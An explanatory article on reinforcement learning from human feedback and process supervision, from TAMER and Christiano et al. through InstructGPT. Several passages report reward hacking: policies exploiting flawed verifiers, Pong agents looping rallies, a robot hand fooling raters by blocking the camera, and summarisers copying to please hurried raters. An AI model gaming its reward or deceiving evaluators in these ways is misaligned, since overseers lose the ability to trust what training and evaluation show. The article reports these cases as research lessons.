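# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and process supervision as ways of turning human judgements into training signal

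## Human judgements, rewards and automatic checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and process supervision are two ways of training an AI model on human judgements. Both rely on the fact that people can often recognise good work that they cannot define in a formula. In RLHF, people compare whole outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and developers turn these comparisons into a numerical score, the reward, and train the model to increase it. In process supervision, people mark individual steps in a piece of reasoning, and these marks supply the reward. Developers use both methods mainly on language models. The main alternative is to have a program check outputs, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known solution.

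### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from scores given to its own outputs, without being shown correct ones. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The policy samples several complete outputs, or rollouts, for the same prompt, and each one is scored. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make rollouts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

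The size of each push depends on the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the formula behind a family of algorithms now common for language models:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu(r)$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If one rollout in four earns 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25, the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure has about −0.58. If all four earn the same score, whether 0 or 1, no rollout scores above the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

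### Why the score is the hard part

The training loop increases whatever reward it is given. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ground truth reward, which would capture exactly what the developers want, from the proxy reward used in training. Developers can rarely write down the ground truth reward, so they maximise the average proxy reward and hope that the ground truth reward rises with it. Two small tasks show where proxy rewards come from and what they miss.

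In one task, a model must summarise a long newspaper article about a bridge closure in two sentences. Summary A gives the dates and the diversion route. Summary B says that corrosion in the supports caused the closure and gives the cost of the repair. Both are accurate, but a commuter would probably want A and a taxpayer B, and there is no single correct summary to check them against.

The other task is the sum 16/64 + 1/4. The model writes:

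- Step 1: cancel the 6 above and below the line in 16/64, which leaves 1/4.
- Step 2: 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong because striking out matching digits is not a valid operation. It works here by luck. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3.

Different kinds of signal can give quite different information about the same output. A rater is a person who compares, scores or marks outputs, and a preference comparison is a rater's statement that one of two outputs is better. An automatic verifier is a program that checks an output.

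| Signal | Bridge summary | Fraction sum |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | "A is better than B", without a reason or a margin | Better than a solution ending in 2/3; worse than one that divides 16 and 64 by 16, if the rater notices the trick |
| Mark on each step | Marks on single sentences at most; a missing fact has no sentence to carry the mark | Step 1 wrong, step 2 right |
| Automatic verifier | Two sentences, as required; nothing on whether they are good ones | Correct, because the answer matches 1/2 |

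A program could also check the steps of the sum, but a simple one would still pass step 1, because 16/64 = 1/4 is true. The model's reason for it is wrong, but a program that checks only the arithmetic would not detect that.

### Judging the result and judging the steps

Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only, and process supervision is feedback on each intermediate step. In the formal definition given in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), each step of a solution has its own true reward. Process supervision supplies the reward for every step, while outcome supervision supplies only the total. The paper treats comparisons between whole solutions as an extension of outcome supervision, so RLHF in its usual form falls under outcome supervision. Either kind of feedback can come from a person or a program. For example, a person can mark a final answer, and a proof checker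 can check a formal proof line by line.

Outcome supervision is the simpler of the two to supply. As *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the final result gets a score, everything before it gets zero, and nobody has to annotate the steps. Its weakness is that training applies a single advantage to the whole rollout. When the fraction sum is scored 1, the digit-cancelling becomes more likely along with the valid addition. When nine sound steps are followed by a slip that makes the answer wrong, all ten steps become less likely. Some of this evens out over many rollouts, since sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, but training will still reinforce a trick that works on most of the training problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists memorised patterns, chance correlations and surface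 cues among the shortcuts that a policy can learn this way.

Process supervision penalises step 1, where the error is. But marking steps requires skilled annotators and can be very expensive. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* adds that a reward based on human marks reflects human preferences, which may not match correctness. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* warns that reasoning chains can become too long when nothing constrains the chain as a whole. For example, if each correct step earns a point, the policy can collect more points by writing unnecessary steps.

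### Four sources of reward

Human raters are the most direct source of training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to copy. They also describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable across annotators.

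A reward model gives new outputs a numerical score in place of raters. Developers train it on judgements already collected, and it is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. When the judgements are comparisons, developers usually fit the reward model using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log odds of preferring output A to output B equal A's reward minus B's.

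For reasoning tasks there are two sorts of reward model, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines side by side. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) takes a question $q$ and a whole response $x$ and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and gives the probability that this next step is correct:

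$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

For the fraction sum, a perfect ORM would return a value near 1, while a perfect PRM would return a value near 0 for the cancelling and near 1 for the addition. If a list of right answers exists, a program can easily label sampled solutions for an ORM by comparing them with the list. There is no such list for labelling single steps.

A model judge is a language model that grades outputs by following written instructions, such as an instruction to choose the bridge summary that would help a commuter more. It can grade work for which nobody has collected human comparisons, and its instructions can change from one day to the next.

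An automatic verifier is a program that applies a fixed rule, such as an answer matcher, a proof checker or a set of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such a program supplies the reward. Some researchers, including Egashira and colleagues, also use "verifier" for model judges. The distinction matters because a person can read a program's rule and work out in advance what it will accept, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a large language model.

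All four sources make mistakes. A false positive is bad work accepted, and a false negative is good work rejected. If the answer matcher looks for the characters "1/2" and a rollout ends in "0.5", the result is a false negative. The digit-cancelling solution is a false positive if the developers wanted sound reasoning, but not if they only wanted right answers. Shang and colleagues take the stricter view and count rewards for mathematics as imperfect proxies, because these rewards usually leave the intermediate steps unchecked and can misread an answer's format. Unit tests are also imperfect, because no finite set of tests covers every input. Comparisons rank outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the corresponding mistake is to rank the worse output higher.

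### Noise, cost and delay

These sources can be compared on three quantities. The first is noise, the error in the scores relative to what an ideal judge would have given. For accept-or-reject signals, noise is measured by two rates, the share of bad outputs that pass and the share of good outputs that fail. If the commuter picks bridge summary A and the taxpayer picks B, neither has made a mistake, but a reward model that must give each summary one number will treat their disagreement like noise.

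Cost per judgement is the money, working time or computing needed for one more score. It excludes setting up the source, which can be the larger part of the total cost. Someone has to write the unit tests, collect the right answers or gather the comparisons for a reward model. Reducing the cost per judgement tends to increase noise. Egashira and colleagues note that an ideal verifier is often too expensive to run in training, or technically impossible, so developers may use smaller models or simple code checkers, whose errors can follow a pattern.

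Delay is the time between an output and its score. It is separate from cost, since a well-paid expert may respond within a minute while a cheap pool of raters may take a week. Delay matters because the policy changes after every round of training, so a score that arrives a week later may be for an output the current policy would no longer produce. The alternative is to halt training until the score arrives.

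Both quantities matter because training needs so many scores. Even in Egashira and colleagues' work with small models on chains of decimal sums, a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each needs 128,000 scores. At one minute per score, a person would need more than 2,100 hours, which is over a working year. With a reward model, raters judge a limited number of outputs beforehand, and the model then scores rollouts without them. But the reward model is trained on judgements of older outputs, so as the policy changes, it has to score kinds of text that no rater ever compared.

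### Random and systematic error

How much harm errors do in training depends on more than how often they occur. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, among outputs of equal true quality, it does not depend on the prompt or the wording of the output. A rater who accidentally presses the wrong button one time in twenty makes errors that are close to random. An error is systematic when it depends on what the prompt or the output contains.

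Take random error first, in a verifier that wrongly fails 20% of correct answers and wrongly passes 20% of incorrect ones. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but it still points the right way, so with more rollouts the policy can learn the same thing more slowly. In general the gap is

$$J = 1 - \text{false negative rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

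The signal vanishes only when $J$ falls to zero, and if $J$ is negative, the signal rewards wrong answers. Nothing the policy writes makes an error in its favour more likely, so the error rates stay the same in every round.

Suppose a verifier passes every output containing a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers contain it before training. Tested at that point, the verifier has the same false positive rate as one that passes 5% of wrong answers at random, but only the first verifier's rate can rise during training. Outputs with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, so training makes the phrase more common, and the false positive rate can climb from 5% towards 100%. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through flaws in the signal instead of by doing the intended task. It can result from ordinary training, without any intention on the model's part.

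The effect on training depends on what the flaw rewards. If the rewarded phrase is a harmless opening word, the policy can add it to any solution. Soon every rollout earns 1, all advantages are zero, and the policy stops improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. A flaw that rewards a bad habit does more damage. For example, if a matcher accepts any text that contains the right answer, a policy could list twenty fractions without working anything out, and an honest attempt that ends in one wrong answer would then score below the average. Training would make honest attempts rarer and could undo skill that the policy already had, which the same paper calls collapse.

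Systematic false negatives usually do less harm. If the matcher rejects "0.5" but accepts "1/2", the policy gets more reward for writing "1/2", and the error stops once it does so. But the policy cannot avoid some rejections. If a verifier fails every answer in some branch of mathematics, all rollouts there score 0, and the policy learns nothing about that branch.

When developers fit a reward model to many human comparisons, random errors largely cancel out, but a bias that most raters share does not. If most raters prefer the longer of two summaries regardless of content, the reward model will score longer summaries higher, and the policy will learn to write them. Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. This limits how far the policy can exploit such a bias, but it also limits real improvement.

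A wrong score also does little harm if the policy hardly ever writes the output in question, and Shang and colleagues prove that some wrong scores even help. In the simplest case they analyse, an output's logit, the number from which the policy computes its probability, grows at a rate equal to that probability times the output's advantage. Suppose the policy writes a dull but acceptable bridge summary half the time, with a true reward of 0.6, and an excellent one 1% of the time, with a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.31. The dull summary's logit then grows at 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069, about 21 times more slowly, so an entirely accurate reward pushes the policy towards the dull summary, at least for a long while. If a reward model wrongly gave the dull summary 0, its logit would fall while the excellent one's rose.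 The proof covers a much simplified policy with one prompt and exact calculations. Even so, it means that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is an incomplete guide to the policy it will produce in training.

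## 2017 to 2019: learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Before 2017, several research groups had trained programs on people's judgements, but only on small problems. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program attempt a task and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. The program fits a model to these key presses and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while another program needed about 120 games to reach 50.

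Scoring single actions becomes difficult when they come quickly. In Knox and Stone's other task, driving a simulated car out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds. That is too fast for anyone to judge each action, so the method had to spread the score from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, in which case the same key press means different things at different times. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to raw screen images. After 15 minutes of feedback, the program often beat its own trainers at the Atari game Bowling. A person still had to follow the program in real time, however, which is practical when a task takes a few thousand time steps to learn but not when it takes millions.

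Other researchers asked for rankings instead of scores. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had an expert compare each complete attempt, or trajectory, with the best one so far. About 15 rankings were enough on two small simulated problems, although a program stood in for the expert. The expert must watch a whole attempt to give each ranking, which yields only one bit of information. The method also described an attempt only by the share of time spent in each type of situation, so it ignored the order of events.

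### Three processes at once

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied comparisons to much larger problems. Their Atari policies trained for 50 million time steps, which is more than 900 hours of play. Nobody could score all of that, so raters compared a small sample of it, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. Three processes ran in parallel, without waiting for one another:

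1. The policy played the game or moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward model's predicted reward.
2. The system took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and showed them to a rater.
3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to the raters' choices, and the updated reward model went back to the first process.

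The rater could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the rater could not compare.

Very short clips are inefficient because a rater needs a moment to understand the scene, however short the clip is. Beyond a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to the length of the clip, and Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which this was true. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

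The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. In the robot tasks, where the size of the true reward varies a lot, a reward model trained to predict which clip had the higher total reward also worked much better than one trained to predict the totals. Neither model did consistently better on the Atari games.

### From a choice to a reward

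The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total $\hat R$ is the sum of these numbers. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to clips. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the two clips' totals are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%.

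Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the rater made:

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \ln \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \ln \hat P(2 \succ 1)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. To reduce the loss, training raises $\hat R_1$ in proportion to $\mu_1 - \hat P(1 \succ 2)$ and lowers $\hat R_2$ by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, one label would change the example as follows:

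| Rater's answer | Loss before the step | New totals | New chance of preferring clip 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.31 | 1.33 and 0.07 | 78% |
| Tie | 0.81 | 1.08 and 0.32 | 68% |
| Clip 2 | 1.31 | 0.83 and 0.57 | 57% |

The unexpected answer moves the totals almost three times as far as the expected one. The table simplifies by treating the totals as two numbers that training can adjust freely. In the real system, a neural network produces them, so one label also changes the reward for similar moments in other clips. This is how the reward model can learn which moments matter even though raters judge only whole clips.

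Raters sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious, and with the plain formula one such mistake could do a lot of damage. If one clip's total is 8 points higher, the formula gives the other clip a chance of about 1 in 3,000 of being preferred, and a mistaken vote for it would pull the totals together almost as strongly as any single vote can. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses are random, which changes the prediction to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. The 73% in the example becomes 71%, and no prediction can go above 95% or below 5%. The mistaken vote in the 8-point case then has less than a hundredth of its former effect, because the formula now allows for random responses.

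### What comparisons cannot show

The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Totals of 6.2 and 5.2 predict the same 73% as 1.2 and 0.2, so no number of comparisons can show whether both clips were good or both were terrible. Doubling 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4 raises the prediction to 88%, so comparisons do affect the size of the reward gap, but that size reflects only how consistently raters choose. If everyone notices that one car is slightly ahead, the gap will be large even if being slightly ahead hardly matters. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before using them.

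*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such gaps in knowledge matter. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, but this does no harm if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Adding 5 to the reward at every time step passes the test if all episodes have the same length, since every policy collects the same bonus. It fails if the policy can influence when an episode ends, because longer episodes then collect a larger bonus. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, since the ending of an episode can reveal what the task is.

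### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the rater. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each reward model predict the rater's choice, and selected the pairs on which their predictions differed most. For example, it would select a pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% before one with 74%, 73% and 72%.

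The idea did not work reliably, and in some tasks picking pairs at random gave better results. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also found no gain over random choice and dropped the ensemble method, which had slowed updates to the reward model. One likely reason is that reward models trained on nearly the same data can make the same mistakes and so not disagree about them.

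### Results on robots and games

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a built-in true reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure results. Most raters were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and the runs with human feedback needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained some policies directly on the true reward, and others on the choices of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

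On the robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as effective and just as effective as the program's error-free ones. Policies trained with 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

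The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, policies learned a lot on most games but often did worse than policies trained on the true score. Human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer comparisons made by the program. On Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. The score rises only when the car overtakes another, which rarely happens by chance, but raters also preferred clips in which the car was catching up. Human feedback helped the simulated four-legged Ant robot in a similar way, since the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

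These comparisons between humans and the program are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other curves average three runs for Atari and five for the robots. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

The saving in human effort is much clearer. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 time steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in training. This is consistent with the paper's figure of under 1%, though Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. Five hours of rating at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing, so for tasks like these, further savings on labels would soon have made little difference to the total cost. The comparisons still carried little information, which Ibarz and colleagues estimated at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's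 time. They found that adding recordings of expert play typically halved the time needed.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no built-in reward. After about 900 comparisons from the researchers, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. The evidence is video, with no measured score.

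### When the comparisons stop early

In all of these runs, raters kept comparing new clips as the policy improved, which is called online collection. In offline collection, all the comparisons come from the starting policy's behaviour, and the reward model then stays fixed. To test whether this difference mattered, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training.

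Training the reward model only on comparisons collected at the start worked poorly. In Pong, a table tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the rallies repeated the same sequence endlessly. A program supplied all the labels without error, and there were about as many as in the full method, so neither noise nor a shortage of labels explains the result. The reward model lacked examples of how a better player behaves. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the model had to estimate rewards for situations on which it had received no feedback, and that it could set them too high.

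Online collection can correct this kind of reward hacking because raters see the strange behaviour in the next clips. Once the policy starts to play endless rallies, raters compare them with clips in which it wins a point.

New comparisons do not help if the raters cannot see the problem. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The raters gave it credit because they were judging a flat image. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to show depth.

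### From video clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Raters picked the best of four pieces of text instead of comparing two clips, so each reading of the prompt covered more options. The formula extends to four options by making the chance of choosing one text $e^{r}$ for that text divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original model so that its text stayed fluent.

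An earlier version had relied on ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, many scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, and the scores drifted during training as raters got used to better text. This drift resembles the rising standards that Knox and Stone had suspected ten years earlier.

In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, either with a happy tone or with vivid physical description. When the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, raters preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement, and neither did collecting choices during training. Fresh comparisons were evidently less important here than in Pong, perhaps because a language model needs very few examples to recognise a happy sentence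 and the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point.

The other tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, were much harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. On both kinds of text, raters preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time over those of a model trained with offline collection. Each comparison used one training run per method, and runs can vary a good deal, so the true advantage may be smaller.

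The summarization policy had mostly learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of its sentences came word for word from the source, and on Reddit posts 71% did, though it usually skipped greetings and other openings without content. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. But they liked its summaries somewhat less than those of a program that just copied the first three sentences of every text.

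Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries and found that 29 and 26, respectively, made only claims that the source supported, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. They had instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so copying was the easiest way to satisfy the raters.

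OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters preferred copied text to accurate human-written summaries because they wanted to work fast, and checking whether a summary copies the source is much quicker than checking whether it is good. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better. In Pong, the reward model had misjudged situations for which it had no labels. The summarization reward model seems to have learned the raters' choices well enough, but those choices did not reflect what the researchers wanted. Asking the same raters to evaluate the finished model could not expose this mismatch.

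Online collection made such problems harder to catch. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them, and by the time the checks identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on their answers. The task was also ambiguous. Two raters who saw the same four Reddit summaries picked the same one only 46% of the time, so it was hard to tell a careless rater from one who disagreed in good faith.

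One failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, so the policy was learning to write what raters liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The raters could see what was happening but couldn't stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

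For later work, the researchers planned to collect labels in batches. Raters would judge a large set of outputs from the current policy, with enough time for proper checks. The researchers would train a reward model on these labels, hold it fixed while the policy trained against it, and then collect a new batch of labels on the improved policy's outputs. A fixed reward model had failed in Pong, so each round would have to end before the policy moved too far from the outputs raters had judged.

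## 2019 to 2023: human preferences train language models

OpenAI researchers carried out the batch plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The models again summarised Reddit posts, but were now GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters compared two summaries at a time in large batches, and between batches the researchers retrained their models on all the labels collected so far. Without the 30-minute deadline, the researchers had time to train the raters, answer their questions in a shared chat room and compare the raters' choices with their own. Before seeing each post, raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because someone who has already read the post can easily miss an ambiguity in the summary.

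Stiennon and colleagues also changed the starting point by training the model to imitate human-written summaries before using human comparisons to improve it. Imitation alone does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones.

Raters preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time. The policies also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters length explained about a third of the gap in preference between the policy and the imitating model. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The larger policy copied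 less heavily than the 2019 policies had. About 46% of the adjacent word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the imitating model.

### InstructGPT: the same method for any instruction

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what users ask. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow almost any kind of written request. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. They also wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, while most later prompts came from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT.

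| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied | What the stage produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 13,000 | A good answer to each prompt | A model that imitates those answers |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers to each prompt | A model that scores new answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | No answers or rankings | The final policy |

The demonstrations come first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already sometimes generates. In the last stage, the policy generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them.

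### From rankings to a reward model

Contractors ranked several answers at once because this yields comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters. For each prompt $x$, training reduced the loss

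$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor ranked higher in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. This is the same Bradley-Terry loss as in the Atari experiments, with whole answers in place of video clips. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as a prompt with 6.

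The pairs from one ranking are closely related. If a contractor ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, and the contractor's opinion of it affects all eight. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new choices less well. Shuffling in effect showed the model each answer up to eight times. The researchers therefore treated all pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same training step. The model then processed each answer only once, which saved computing, and it predicted new choices much better.

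Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the researchers shifted the scores to give the contractors' demonstrations an average score of zero. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

### What the policy maximises

In the third stage, the policy tries to earn a high score without moving far from the model that imitated the demonstrations. The full objective is

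$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the imitating model, which stays fixed. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than the imitating model does. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$.

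Suppose the policy can write two answers, A and B, each 50 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The reward model scores A higher, but the policy has moved further from the imitating model on A than on B. Each token of A is 1.65 times as likely under the policy as under the imitating model, and each token of B is 1.105 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.5 and 0.1.

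| | Reward model's score | Sum of log ratios | Penalty at β = 0.02 | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.5 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 1.2 | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Answer B has the higher total, although the reward model scored it lower. If $\beta$ were 0.01, A would have the higher total, with 1.25 to B's 1.15.

Stiennon and colleagues, who used $\beta = 0.05$, give two reasons for the penalty. It prevents training from narrowing the policy's answers to a single type, and it keeps them similar to the answers the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because raters judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

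Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The last term of the objective, with $\gamma = 27.8$, adds further training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from, which reversed most of the decline. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the test results.

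### How the policy is updated

The algorithm that adjusts the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A separate value model predicts the reward, and this prediction is the baseline for the advantage $A$. PPO then compares the probability of each token under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two, the quantity to maximise is

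$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising the probability above 12% does not increase PPO's objective any further for that batch. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 8%. Without such a limit, several updates on the same batch can change the policy so much that it stops working. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each method on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

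Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers, but many small moves can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the imitating model.

### Preferred to a model 100 times larger

Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

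The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, which could have favoured InstructGPT. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and a separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. The result is therefore fairly reliable for these users and this kind of rater. GPT-3 already had many of the necessary abilities but often failed to apply them to the request, so the result doesn't mean that the small model had more knowledge than the large one.

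Other measures improved less evenly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. Tests for social bias showed no significant improvement.

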